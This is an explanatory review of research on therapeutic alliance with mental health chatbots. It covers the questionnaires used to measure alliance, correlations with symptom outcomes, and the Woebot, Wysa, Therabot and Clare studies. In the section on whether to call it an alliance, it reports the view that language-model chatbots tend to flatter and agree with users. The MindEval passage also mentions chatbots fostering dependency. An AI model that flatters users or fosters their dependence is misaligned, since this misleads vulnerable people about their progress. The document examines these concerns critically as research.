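# Does Therapeutic Alliance with Chatbots Predict Mental Health Outcomes?

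## What therapeutic alliance is and why it is measured with chatbots

Therapeutic alliance is the working relationship between a person in psychological treatment and whoever provides it. Researchers have measured it in psychotherapy since the late 1970s because patients who rate it highly tend to have better outcomes. In recent years, they have asked similar questions of people who use chatbots for their mental health, and many of those users rate the relationship about as highly as patients rate theirs with a human therapist. It is much less clear whether these ratings predict chatbot users' mental health outcomes.

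A student who has felt low since the autumn might start typing to a chatbot most evenings. After two weeks, the student rates it warmly, feeling that it understands, never judges, and offers exercises that make sense. A month later, the student repeats a depression questionnaire. The score may have halved, or it may be unchanged even though the student still looks forward to the conversations. The question is whether the rating in week two helped predict which would happen.

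### Goals, tasks and bonds

The idea of a therapeutic alliance came from psychoanalysis, and most researchers now use the psychologist Edward Bordin's version of it. His 1979 paper, *The Generalizability of the Psychoanalytic Concept of the Working Alliance*, divides the alliance into agreement on goals, agreement on tasks, and a bond.

Goal agreement means that patient and therapist want the treatment to change the same thing. Bordin pointed out that this agreement can be hard to reach. Psychoanalytic treatment, for example, aims to change the patient's own ways of thinking and acting, on the assumption that they contribute to the distress, and a person who is going hungry has no use for that. The same mismatch can happen with a chatbot. Most chatbots that researchers have tested deliver cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which works on patterns of thought and behaviour. A student who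 suspects they are too hard on themselves shares that goal from the start, but someone whose low mood began with an eviction notice may like the program and still find its goal irrelevant to their problem.

Tasks are what the two sides do. A behaviour therapist might ask a patient to keep a daily record of the times they stood up for themselves, and Bordin thought such a task would help only as far as the therapist could connect it to the patient's own sense of what was wrong. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* (Im and Woo, 2025) describes the chatbot equivalents: the user notices an automatic negative thought and tries another interpretation of it, schedules a pleasant activity, or does a breathing exercise. Task agreement is higher when the user sees why writing down a thought should help than when it feels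 like homework.

The bond covers liking, trust and feeling cared for. It is what most people mean when they say that a chatbot "gets" them. Im and Woo list some techniques that encourage it, including using the person's name, affirming language and a non-judgemental tone. Bordin held that bonds differ in kind as well as in strength. The trust that develops when a person fills in a daily form differs from the trust that develops when a therapist shares their own feelings, but neither is necessarily stronger.

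Bordin called the alliance "one of the keys, if not the key, to the change process", and he expected it to apply outside therapy too, between student and teacher, community group and leader, and even child and parent. He had little direct evidence at the time, mainly a follow-up of 42 patients at the Menninger Clinic, in which the type of treatment made no marked difference to outcome and the alliance appeared to be the main means of change.

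The idea of alliance is harder to apply to a chatbot than to a teacher because it was conceived as a relationship between two parties. In their large review, *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy*, Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues (2018) describe the alliance as mutual collaboration and note that a strong one often comes out of negotiation. A therapist can object to a patient's goal and give their own rating of how the work is going. When designers have fixed a chatbot's goals and exercises in advance, "agreement" means only that the user accepts them. In *Does the Digital Therapeutic Alliance Exist?*, a review of 28 studies of AI-driven and other digital treatments, Malouin-Lachance, Capolupo and colleagues (2025) kept Bordin's three parts of the alliance but expected each to take a different form with a machine. They also observed that most chatbot research measures only satisfaction and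 engagement, and that few studies look at all three parts. Whether existing questionnaires can measure alliance with a chatbot well is a separate problem.

### Rule-based, generative and companion chatbots

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a chatbot that picked out keywords from what users typed and turned them into prompts. If a user mentioned their mother, ELIZA asked them to say more about her. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* recounts that, to Weizenbaum's surprise, users found ELIZA comforting and empathetic, although it understood nothing they typed.

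ELIZA was a rule-based chatbot, a program that uses rules or classifiers to select from replies people have written in advance. Woebot, Wysa and Tess are the best-known examples in mental health. A clinician can check every sentence before a user sees it, but the replies can be stiff. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* describes their language as seminatural and argues that its lack of flexibility often hinders an alliance.

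A generative chatbot uses a large language model to write each reply from scratch. The most prominent trial of one tested Therabot. ChatGPT and other general-purpose assistants work the same way. Clinicians did not design them for emotional support, but roughly 25% to 50% of respondents in surveys from Germany, the UK and the US use them for it, depending on the survey.

Companion chatbots differ from both in their purpose rather than in how they are built. People use them mainly for company and may not have a treatment goal. A user may feel very close to one, but it is hard to say what "agreement on tasks" would mean in that relationship.

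These boundaries have moved. Im and Woo class Wysa as a hybrid, with scripted safeguards around machine-learning components, and *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* notes that Wysa now also includes generative technology. Woebot, which dates from 2017, closed its app in 2025. The published evidence lags behind the products. Of the ten randomised trials in Im and Woo's review, only the Therabot trial tested a chatbot that they describe as generative. Results for Woebot or an older version of Wysa may not apply to the chatbots people download today.

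### Symptom scores, trials and correlations

Most of the studies measure mental health with two short self-report questionnaires. The PHQ-9 asks how often, over the past two weeks, a person has had each of nine symptoms of depression, such as low mood or trouble sleeping. Each answer scores 0 to 3, so the total runs from 0 to 27. The GAD-7 does the same for anxiety with seven questions and a range of 0 to 21. On both, higher scores mean more severe symptoms.

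A fall in symptom scores is weak evidence by itself that a chatbot works, because people tend to seek help when they feel worst and many would have improved anyway. Randomised trials address this by assigning people by chance to the chatbot or a comparison group. The comparison group is often a waiting list, whose members get the program after the study ends. This design accounts for natural recovery, but it cannot separate the effect of the chatbot's methods from the effect of simply getting something. Some trials use more demanding comparisons. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a generative therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT, or questionnaires alone.

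Pooled results suggest that chatbots help somewhat with depression and less, if at all, with anxiety. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* summarizes earlier reviews, one of which combined 18 studies and found a difference of 0.26 standard deviations for depression and 0.19 for anxiety. If PHQ-9 scores in a sample have a standard deviation of 5 points, 0.26 is a little over one point. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* reports a larger difference for depression, 0.40, and almost none for anxiety across eight studies.

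Trial results don't directly show whether alliance matters, because a trial compares the average outcome of people who had the chatbot with that of people who did not. The alliance question is whether, among the people who had the chatbot, those who felt more connected to it improved more. A chatbot could work well on average without alliance playing any part. It could also have no effect on average even if the few people who improved were the ones who felt connected to it.

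Researchers address that question with a correlation, written *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. At 0, someone's alliance rating doesn't help predict their outcome, and at 1 it predicts the outcome exactly. Squaring *r* gives the "variance explained", which is the share of the variation in outcomes associated with differences in alliance. An *r* of 0.1 therefore explains 1%, 0.3 explains 9% and 0.5 explains 25%.

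Correlations may be easier to picture as counts of people than as percentages of variance. Assuming that alliance and improvement both follow a bell curve, 50 of every 100 users with above-average alliance would also improve more than average if the two were unrelated. The number rises to 53 with *r* at 0.1, 60 at 0.3, and 67 at 0.5. Psychologists would call 0.5 a large correlation, but about one in three users with above-average alliance would still improve less than average.

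Lower PHQ-9 scores are better, so a helpful alliance would correlate negatively with them. Reviewers usually flip the sign so that a positive *r* means that a stronger alliance goes with a better outcome. The figures below use this convention.

### The benchmark from human treatment

Nearly everyone quotes the correlation between alliance and outcome that Flückiger and colleagues found. They combined 295 independent samples of adults in face-to-face therapy, from studies published between 1978 and 2017, and found *r* = 0.278 (95% confidence interval 0.256 to 0.299). A 2011 meta-analysis of 190 samples had found the same correlation to three decimal places. A correlation of this size accounts for about 8% of the variance in outcomes, or 59 people in the count of 100 above.

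The relationship between alliance and outcome is real but modest. The correlation did not differ reliably between cognitive behavioural, psychodynamic, humanistic and interpersonal therapy, although it was weaker in patients with substance use or eating disorders (about 0.14 and 0.15 after statistical adjustment). Results varied widely between studies, and about 70% of that variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. A correlation of 0.05 or 0.45 in a single new study would therefore not be surprising.

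The timing of the rating matters if alliance is to be used as a forecast. The adjusted correlation with outcome was 0.22 when patients rated alliance in the first five sessions and 0.30 when they rated it near the end of treatment. Two things measured at nearly the same time usually correlate more strongly, and by the end patients may also rate the therapist highly because they already feel better. To check how much of the link such factors could explain, Flückiger and colleagues compared the correlation with and without an adjustment for patients' starting condition and early progress. Across the 66 studies that reported both, the adjustment lowered it only from 0.25 to 0.22. This makes it less likely that alliance is merely a by-product of who the patients were or how they began, though the adjustment can account only for factors that researchers measured.

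Remote therapy is a closer comparison for a chatbot than face-to-face therapy, and estimates of its alliance-outcome correlation have fallen over time. Flückiger and colleagues pooled a separate group of studies of therapy by internet, email, video or phone and found a correlation of 0.275, almost the same as the face-to-face result. *The Alliance-Outcome Relation in Internet-Based Interventions for Psychological Disorders* (Probst, Berger and Flückiger, 2019) reported 0.252. Both estimates rest on 18 publications with 23 samples and nearly the same number of participants, so they are almost certainly not independent. The newest estimate, from *Alliance in internet-based interventions* (2026), is 0.21, based on 40 samples.

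Both dedicated internet meta-analyses also examined the parts of the alliance separately, and in both the bond predicted outcomes less strongly than the other parts. Probst and colleagues found 0.28 for tasks and 0.16 for the bond. The 2026 analysis found 0.25 for tasks, 0.19 for goals and 0.12 for the bond. This is awkward for anyone interested in felt closeness, because that is what the bond items measure.

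An internet programme typically consists of online lessons and exercises, with or without a human guide. *Working alliance and its link to guidance in an internet-based intervention* (Haaf, Schefft and colleagues, 2024) compared two versions of Selfapy, a 12-week German programme for depression. In the guided version a therapist rang patients every week, while in the other patients worked alone. A guided patient's "alliance" may be with the therapist, the lessons, or both. In either version, the programme itself does not hold a conversation as a chatbot does.

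The lowest figure is for teletherapy. *The association between quality of therapeutic alliance and treatment outcomes in teletherapy* (2024) covers 31 studies of therapy by video or telephone and reports *r* = 0.15, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.24.

| Treatment | Source | Samples | People | *r* | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face-to-face therapy | Flückiger and colleagues | 295 | about 30,000 | 0.28 | 8% |
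| Internet-based programmes, 2019 | Probst and colleagues | 23 | 1,177 | 0.25 | 6% |
| Internet-based programmes, 2026 | *Alliance in internet-based interventions* | 40 | 2,864 | 0.21 | 4% |
| Video or telephone therapy | *The association between quality of therapeutic alliance and treatment outcomes in teletherapy* | 34 | 4,862 | 0.15 | 2% |

The estimated correlation between alliance and outcome does not fall steadily as the therapist's involvement decreases. It is weaker for video calls with a live therapist than for online lessons, though the confidence intervals are wide enough that the difference may be noise. Before looking at any chatbot data, it would be fair to expect a correlation between 0.15 and 0.28 for a chatbot, and nearer the bottom of that range for the bond alone.

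### From therapists to chatbots

Researchers have practical reasons for using alliance questionnaires with chatbots. A short questionnaire costs very little and gives a result within weeks, before anyone knows who will recover. Flückiger and colleagues point out that researchers cannot ethically assign patients to a good or bad relationship with their therapist, which leaves open whether a better alliance causes better outcomes. Chatbots make it easier to study this experimentally, because a developer can vary how warmly the program replies to different users.

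The main motive, however, is an inference from the therapy figures. *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots*, a diary study of users, cites the 0.278 correlation as part of its case for studying alliance with chatbots at all. Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. With human therapists, patients who report a stronger alliance have better outcomes.
2. Users report an alliance with chatbots.
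3. Therefore users who report a stronger alliance with a chatbot will have better outcomes.

The finding that alliance with human therapists predicts outcomes is about as secure as findings in psychotherapy research get, though the correlation is below 0.3. Users also report an alliance with chatbots; in the Therabot trial, the average rating was about 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 5. Concluding that this alliance also predicts outcomes requires new evidence, because an average doesn't show whether users who give higher ratings improve more. If every Therabot user had given a rating of exactly 3.6, the average would still look respectable, but the ratings could not predict who improved.

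It is reasonable to expect the correlation between alliance and outcomes to extend to chatbots. Bordin defined the alliance so that it would apply to any attempt at change, and the correlation has been found in online lessons as well as in-person therapy. In the 2026 meta-analysis, it did not differ reliably between treatments with and without face-to-face contact. The alliance might also help without a human therapist, because a user who believes that an exercise fits their problem is more likely to do it, whoever or whatever suggested it.

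But part of the link between alliance and outcome in ordinary therapy comes from differences between therapists. *Psychotherapy Works*, an overview of the field, reports that some therapists build better alliances than others and that their patients do somewhat better as a result. When everyone in a study uses the same chatbot, only the users and their conversations differ. A trusting, hopeful person might rate any chatbot highly and also recover faster, in which case the rating would mostly reflect the person rather than the chatbot. This is a reason to expect the correlation to be smaller with chatbots, or to mean something different.

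Much of the readily available evidence concerns chatbot use rather than health. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, a survey in which four out of five respondents viewed such conversations positively, found that people with higher alliance scores used the chatbot more often, with a correlation of 0.26. Malouin-Lachance and colleagues likewise hypothesized that greater perceived empathy and trust would increase engagement and adherence. More use may well lead to improvement, but a person can use a chatbot every night without becoming less depressed.

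The missing evidence would come from measuring alliance with a chatbot early on and symptoms later, in the same people. The trials could have collected these data along the way, but Im and Woo list an alliance result for only two of the 14 studies in their review. *Association between working alliance and treatment outcomes in a mobile health intervention* (Schläpfer, Barth and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison directly. It uses data from a trial in which CanRelax, an app with a built-in chatbot, reduced distress in adults with cancer.

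## Choosing a questionnaire for alliance with a chatbot

No standard questionnaire exists for alliance with a chatbot. Most researchers still take one that psychologists wrote for therapy patients and change a few words. In *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance and Human-Computer Interaction*, D'Alfonso and colleagues (2020) called this convenient as a starting point but unsatisfactory, because it misses what is particular to digital treatment. Because researchers adapt the questionnaires, an alliance score means little unless the reader knows how the items were worded and whom they were about.

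### The questionnaires in use

Researchers usually start with the short revised form of the Working Alliance Inventory, the WAI-SR. It has 12 items, four each for goals, tasks and the bond. Patients answer on a scale from 1 ("seldom") to 5 ("always"), and the score for each part is the average of its four items (*CARE*, 2026). To use it with a chatbot, researchers replace "therapist" with the chatbot's name. Schäfer, Krause and Köhler (2026) did this in *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance With a Large Language Model–Enabled Mental Health* with Clare, a generative chatbot that people can phone or text.

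The WAI-I, a version for internet interventions, also has 12 items and a five-point scale. Gómez Penedo, Berger and colleagues (2020) tested it on 223 patients in an online programme for depression in *The Working Alliance Inventory for guided Internet interventions (WAI-I)*. One item reads "The goals of the online program are important goals for me." The bond items, however, are about a person, for example whether the patient feels appreciated by the psychologist who supports them (*The Association of Therapeutic Alliance With Long-Term Outcome*). CanRelax had no psychologist, so Schläpfer and colleagues asked about the app in the task and goal items and about "Lumy", its chatbot character, in the bond items.

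Other researchers have developed scales for apps. The Digital Working Alliance Inventory (D-WAI) has six items, two for each part of the alliance, which users rate from 1 to 7. One item is about whether the user trusts the app to guide them towards their personal goals. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* applied a Dutch translation to ChatGPT and similar assistants, with 7 meaning strong agreement, and added up the ratings for a total between 6 and 42. *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots* describes the scale in reverse, with 7 meaning strong disagreement and low scores indicating a strong alliance. A total of 12 would mean a weak alliance in the first paper but a strong one in the second, so anyone comparing published D-WAI scores needs to check which way the scale ran.

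The mobile Agnew Relationship Measure (mARM) is the longest of these scales, with 25 items covering bond, partnership, confidence, openness and client initiative. In *Assessing therapeutic alliance in the context of mHealth interventions*, Berry, Salter and colleagues (2018) interviewed nine mental health service users about an app for early psychosis, then asked 14 service users and 10 staff how relevant each adapted item was. Schäfer and colleagues later gave the mARM to Clare's users, replacing "the app" with "Clare".

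| Questionnaire | Items | Answers | Usual score | Written for | Used with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAI-SR | 12 | 1 to 5 | average, 1 to 5 | patients of human therapists | Therabot, Clare |
| WAI-I | 12 | 1 to 5 | average, 1 to 5 | online programmes with a human guide | Lumy in CanRelax |
| D-WAI | 6 | 1 to 7 | sum, 6 to 42 | smartphone apps without a guide | ChatGPT and similar assistants |
| mARM | 25 | 1 to 7 | average, 1 to 7 | mental health apps | Clare |

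Some studies use only part of a questionnaire. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026) measured alliance with Ash, a generative mental health chatbot, using one item, "Ash and I are working towards mutually agreed upon goals." This covers agreement on goals but not tasks or the bond. *The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda*, a trial of relationship support, included almost the same sentence in a set of six items, each answered from 1 to 6. A score of 3.5 is the midpoint of that scale but above the midpoint of the WAI-SR.

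### Scoring one user

Suppose that someone fills in the WAI-SR about a chatbot after two weeks and gives these answers:

| Part | Four answers | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | 4, 3, 4, 3 | 14 | 3.50 |
| Tasks | 3, 2, 3, 3 | 11 | 2.75 |
| Bond | 5, 5, 4, 5 | 19 | 4.75 |
| Total | all 12 | 44 | 3.67 |

The total of 3.67 is above 3.45, the cut-off for a high alliance that Schäfer and colleagues took from research on human therapy. But this user is very fond of the chatbot and much less sure about its exercises. Someone with the opposite pattern, 4.75 for tasks and 2.75 for the bond, would get the same total, so readers can't distinguish the two users if a study publishes only totals.

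Some researchers report the sum instead. *Development of Therapeutic Alliance and Social Presence in a Digital Intervention* scored the WAI-I out of 60, which would give this user 44. That is two-thirds of the way up the scale, not 73%, because the lowest possible sum is 12. The answer labels can also mislead. On the WAI-SR, a 3 means "fairly often", so an average of 3 is already mildly favourable, whereas the neutral point of the mARM is 4 out of 7.

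### Reliability and validity

Researchers usually report reliability as Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely people's answers to the different items go together. In its simplest form,

α = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄)

where k is the number of items and r̄ is the average correlation between them. For the CanRelax users, alpha was 0.91 across all 12 items, and 0.86 for the bond, 0.83 for tasks and 0.77 for goals. The six-item D-WAI reached 0.83 among members of the Belgian public and 0.73 among students. The two totals, 0.91 and 0.83, are closer than they look. Both imply an average correlation of about 0.45 between items, and the longer scale gets the higher alpha because it is longer. The students' answers hung together less well, with an average correlation of about 0.31.

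These figures are respectable, but a high alpha only shows that the items measure something consistently. If some people rate every item high because they enjoy the app, and others rate every item low because they don't, alpha will be high even if nobody thought about goals or tasks.

It is harder to establish that a scale is valid, meaning that it measures alliance and not something else. Gómez Penedo and colleagues supported the WAI-I's validity partly by relating its scores to patients' satisfaction with treatment. This is a sensible check, since people who work well with a therapist should be more satisfied, but it can't rule out that the WAI-I mostly measures satisfaction. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that alliance scores for Clare could also reflect satisfaction, prior expectations, or the habit of seeing human qualities in software. They used both the WAI-SR and the mARM, and concluded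 that alliance questionnaires still need validation for AI.

### Where the items fit badly

Many items are worded as if the chatbot were a person. The Ash item implies that the chatbot has goals and has agreed to share the user's. One WAI-SR bond item is about whether the user and the chatbot respect each other. A user who takes such an item literally may give a 1 to a chatbot that helped a great deal, while another may give a 5 and mean only that the exercises suited them.

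People can also answer these questions about someone they have never dealt with, so a completed bond scale is poor evidence that a relationship exists. In *Motive-Oriented, Personalized, Internet-Based Interventions for Depression*, participants looked at excerpts from an online programme and learned from them that a contact person was available. They then completed an adapted WAI about this person, although they had never interacted with them.

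The CanRelax wording has a different weakness, because its bond items are about the character, Lumy, and its task items are about the app. A user might love Lumy but find the relaxation exercises dull. Schläpfer and colleagues acknowledge that rating an app and a character together may differ from rating one partner. The split may also affect how many dimensions the alliance appears to have. Gómez Penedo and colleagues found two in the WAI-I, one for bond and one for tasks and goals, but the bond items are about the psychologist and the task and goal items are about the programme. *Working Alliance Inventory for Online Interventions-Short Form (WAI-TECH-SF)* found a single dimension when 193 patients with depression rated an online programme alone. Other differences between the studies could explain the different results, but naming the same partner in every item would be safer.

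Bond scores also tend to cluster at the top of the scale. At least a quarter of the CanRelax users gave Lumy the highest possible answer on all four bond items. The scale can't show whether some of these users felt a stronger bond than others, which makes any true correlation with later symptoms harder to detect.

Finally, only the user rates the alliance with a chatbot. In human therapy, the therapist or an outside observer can also complete a version of the WAI. According to *Observing the Working Alliance in Videoconferencing Psychotherapy for Alcohol Addiction*, clients tend to give higher scores than therapists, but the therapist and observer versions have been more closely related to outcomes. Researchers often use only the client version even when a therapist is available. In *Responsible Relations*, a review of text-based digital therapy, 17 of the 19 studies that used the WAI did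 so.

An observer can judge a chatbot's behavior, even though the chatbot has no experience of the relationship to report. *MindEval* (2025), a benchmark for language models in mental health conversations, includes a scale from 1 to 6 for maintaining the alliance. A chatbot gets a 1 if it ignores signs of trouble, dismisses feedback or fosters dependency, and a 6 if it notices and repairs misunderstandings and guards against dependency. Because the scale doesn't measure how connected the user felt, it could supplement a user's rating but not replace it.

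### What users mean by a bond

Tick-box answers don't show what people had in mind. *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots* comes closer because it used weekly interviews instead of an alliance questionnaire, so people described the relationship in their own words. The participants were 26 university students in New Zealand who used Woebot and Wysa for two weeks each, in random order. Both chatbots were mainly rule-based during the study, in 2022 and 2023.

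The researchers sorted participants' descriptions of the chatbots into Bond, Light Bond and No Bond. Participants with a bond compared the chatbot to a friend, coach or therapist. Those with a light bond called it "a friend but not too close" or "a long-distance coach", and one of them somewhat missed Woebot after stopping. Those with no bond called it a tool or a stranger. Eighteen of the 26 participants formed a bond or light bond with at least one of the two chatbots.

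In the individual results, ten people felt some bond with one chatbot and none with the other, so the chatbot clearly made a difference. But eight bonded with both and eight with neither, so the ratings could still largely reflect how trusting each person is.

Small features of the scripts affected how participants felt about the chatbot. When Woebot brought up something a participant had mentioned earlier, the participant felt that it "remembered and cared". Another felt supported because the chatbot spoke of "we", as though the two were a team. A designer can easily add "we" to a script, and doing so seems likely to raise scores on any questionnaire item about working together.

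Bonds broke just as easily. One participant in a bad mood hoped for comfort and got a list of hotlines. Something in Wysa reminded another participant that it was "just an app" whose developer needed good ratings, yet the researchers still classed this second person as bonded with both chatbots. People can evidently report a bond without believing it is returned, so a literal reading of "mutual" items is less of a problem than it first appears.

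Participants also understood "bond" more broadly than Bordin did. Their reasons for feeling close included good advice, useful exercises and the freedom to choose the topic, which he would have counted under tasks and goals. How close they felt also changed from week to week, as some grew bored and others found something helpful, so a single rating in week two would miss these changes.

All the participants studied computer science or psychology. The researchers tracked their well-being but did not test whether it improved more in those who bonded with the chatbot, so the study helps clarify what such a bond means but not whether it predicts outcomes.

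### Whether to call it an alliance

Researchers call alliance with software a "digital therapeutic alliance" or "digital working alliance". Schläpfer and colleagues define it as the collaborative relationship between a user and a digital health intervention. Malouin-Lachance and colleagues, who found no standard definition, added user engagement and whatever helps or hinders the treatment to Bordin's three parts. But if frequent use is part of alliance, researchers can't properly test whether alliance leads to frequent use.

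Some evidence suggests that the concept of alliance applies to programmes as well as people. Luo, Bugatti and colleagues (2022), in *Conceptual Invariance, Trajectories, and Outcome Associations of Working Alliance*, pointed out that scores can be compared between settings only if the items mean the same thing in each. They randomly assigned 145 adults to an online programme alone or with text or video messages from a clinician, and found that the alliance items worked the same way in all three groups. This supports using one scale with and without human support. It doesn't show that the scale means the same for a chatbot as for a therapist, since every group rated an online programme and none used a chatbot.

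Cadena, Walther and Brünahl (2026), in *From Alliance to Nexus*, think the extension is premature, mainly because chatbots built on language models tend to flatter and agree with users. Therapists sometimes have to challenge a patient's beliefs, which can strain the relationship, but repairing the strain can strengthen it and bring new insight. The paper argues that a user cannot really agree on goals with something that never objects, and that a high score may only mean that the chatbot repeated the user's goals back.

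They propose the term "digital therapeutic nexus" for a connection between a person and something of a different nature, and divide it into three levels:

- **Informational:** the chatbot gives facts or instructions, such as the steps of a breathing exercise, and doesn't respond to feelings.
- **Supportive:** it validates feelings and asks follow-up questions, but its advice stays general and it avoids confrontation.
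- **Transformational:** it draws on the person's history, challenges them when appropriate, and repairs the relationship afterwards.

Cadena and colleagues give the example of a person who has slept badly since a divorce and fears that everyone will leave. A supportive chatbot would express sympathy and list things that might help. A transformational chatbot would ask about the person's divorce, earlier relationships and current support, and then work with the person to make a plan for their sleep and job. Cadena and colleagues place all current systems at the first two levels. They recommend that researchers classify a chatbot first and use alliance scales, preferably the mARM, only if it is at the third level.

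The argument about disagreement is a good one for generative chatbots, but it fits scripted ones less well. One diary participant complained that Woebot had kept them on a subject they wanted to leave, and it gave them no way to negotiate. The goal items are doubtful for both kinds of chatbot, because a generative one can flatter users into agreement and a scripted one can leave them no way to disagree.

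The measurement rule is less convincing. Cadena and colleagues expect supportive chatbots to offer comfort but leave people largely where they were. Testing that prediction means measuring felt connection and later symptoms in people who use such chatbots, which the rule would forbid. Pooled trials already show modest improvements in depression, which count against the strongest form of the prediction. The classification is also untested. The paper is a viewpoint with no new data, and Cadena and colleagues invite others to validate their checklist.

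An alliance rating can predict recovery whether or not a chatbot is capable of an alliance, just as a patient's confidence in a pill might predict recovery even though the patient has no relationship with the pill. But the nexus argument adds a reason not to assume that the correlation found in human therapy also holds for chatbots, because the same questionnaire items may mean something different when the partner is software.

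## Reading high average alliance scores

The claim that people bond with chatbots as they do with therapists rests on average alliance scores of about 3.4 to 3.8 out of 5. These scores come from a few studies, most of which surveyed users during their first week of use.

### Woebot and Wysa

The claim goes back to Woebot, when it was still a rule-based chatbot. *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent* (Darcy, Daniels and colleagues, 2021) used data from people who signed up between November 2019 and August 2020. A few days after they registered, Woebot offered them the WAI-SR and two questions about depression in the chat. The 36,070 people who answered within five days had an average WAI-SR score of 3.36.

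The "human-level" score was for the bond, which averaged 3.84. Darcy and colleagues compared this with averages of 4.0 for individual CBT and 3.8 for group CBT from earlier research. Agreement on goals averaged 3.25 and agreement on tasks 2.99. Users gave their highest rating, 4.20, to the statement that they and Woebot respected each other, and their lowest, 2.53, to the statement that the sessions had made them clearer about how they might change. These ratings may be reasonable after less than a week of use, but they suggest that people liked the program more than they had learned from it.

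In *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)*, Beatty, Malik and colleagues (2022) did much the same with Wysa in December 2021, when its staff still wrote all its replies. They analysed ratings from 1,205 new users who had screened positive for anxiety or depression. The average rating was 3.64 overall and 3.98 for the bond. Three days later, 226 of these users rated Wysa again and gave an average of 3.75.

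In their abstract, Beatty and colleagues describe the rise in the average from 3.64 to 3.75 as an improvement over time, although their tests found no significant difference. The first average also includes everyone, while the second includes only the people who came back. If those people had liked Wysa more from the start, the average would have risen without anyone changing their mind.

The Wysa study also searched users' conversations for unprompted signs of a bond. It found that 212 users expressed gratitude and 15 complained of being misunderstood. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the search terms for gratitude included "thank you", which many people type out of habit.

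### The Therabot trial

Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College published the Therabot trial in March 2025. They used online adverts to recruit 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. For four weeks the app prompted users every day to chat, and for another four weeks they could still use it without prompts.

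The National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an independent appraisal of the trial, reports that PHQ-9 scores in the Therabot group fell by an average of 6.1 points after four weeks and 7.9 after eight, compared with 2.6 and 4.2 in the waiting-list group. Therabot users therefore improved by about 3.5 points more than they probably would have without it. This is a large benefit compared with the roughly one point that pooled chatbot trials suggest. At four weeks, the differences for anxiety and concerns about weight were also large, at about 0.8 standard deviations.

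Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports the trial's best-known figure, a 51% average reduction in symptoms among people with depression. This figure is more favorable because it counts all the improvement in the Therabot group, including whatever would have happened anyway. At eight weeks, the waiting-list group's symptoms had fallen more than half as much as the Therabot group's.

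Therabot's average alliance score was 3.59, which Dartmouth's Center for Technology and Behavioral Health describes as similar to scores in ordinary outpatient therapy. On average, users sent 260 messages and used the app on 24 days, for about six hours in total, so they had a lot of experience to base their ratings on. Jacobson said that the team had not expected people to "almost treat the software like a friend".

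The two findings together don't show that Therabot worked because people bonded with it. The trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, so it can't separate the effect of the bond from the effects of the exercises, the daily prompts or the chance to write about a bad day. It also wasn't blinded, and about 27% of participants were already receiving other treatment. John Torous, a psychiatrist who had no part in the trial, came close to crediting the bond in The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025). He called the alliance ratings promising because alliance is often one of the best predictors of how well psychotherapy works.

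### The Clare studies

Clare is the only one of these chatbots with published alliance ratings from both the first days and two months later. *Exploring user characteristics, motives, and expectations and the therapeutic alliance* (Schäfer, Krause and Köhler, 2025) surveyed 527 people who had responded to adverts on social media and Google. Of these, 86% were lonely and 69% screened positive for anxiety. Three to five days after they started, 348 of them gave Clare an average alliance rating of 3.76. Goals, tasks and the bond all scored between 3.7 and 3.9, without the gap that appeared with Woebot.

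In the follow-up, published in November 2026, Schäfer and colleagues found that only 53 of the 348 had kept using Clare and completed the questionnaires at four weeks, and 21 had done so at eight weeks. Those 53 also used it less over time, averaging 1.8 calls and 10 messages in the first week but 0.4 calls and fewer than three messages in the fourth.

Their scores on the PHQ-4, a short questionnaire for depression and anxiety that runs from 0 to 12, fell by 0.7 points in four weeks, with an interval that just includes zero. Social anxiety fell and satisfaction with life rose, while loneliness became slightly worse. The study had no control group, so we can't tell whether Clare caused any of these changes.

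| Chatbot | Source | When users rated it | People who could have rated it | People who did | Average WAI-SR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woebot | Darcy and colleagues | within 5 days | 177,212 | 36,070 (20%) | 3.36 |
| Wysa | Beatty and colleagues | within 5 days | 67,215 | 1,205 (2%) | 3.64 |
| Wysa, second rating | Beatty and colleagues | 3 days later | 1,205 | 226 (19%) | 3.75 |
| Therabot | Center for Technology and Behavioral Health | after 4 weeks of use | 106 | nearly all | 3.59 |
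| Clare | Schäfer and colleagues, 2025 | after 3 to 5 days | 527 | 348 (66%) | 3.76 |
| Clare, week 4 | Schäfer and colleagues, 2026 | 4 weeks | 348 | 53 (15%) | 3.40 |
| Clare, week 8 | Schäfer and colleagues, 2026 | 8 weeks | 348 | 21 (6%) | 3.34 |

The share for Wysa looks especially low partly because the study left out people who didn't screen positive for anxiety or depression. The Therabot study lost by far the fewest people, with seven withdrawals or losses among all 210 participants. Its average alliance score is lower than the first-week averages for Wysa and Clare.

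### Where the human scores come from

None of these studies collected alliance ratings from patients of human therapists. The researchers took the scores for human therapists from other papers, often the same ones. The Woebot, Wysa and 2025 Clare papers all use a study of outpatients by Munder and colleagues and a study of group CBT by Jasper and colleagues. According to Beatty and colleagues, there were 88 people in the outpatient group and 26 in the CBT group. The group CBT was for chronic tinnitus, not depression or anxiety.

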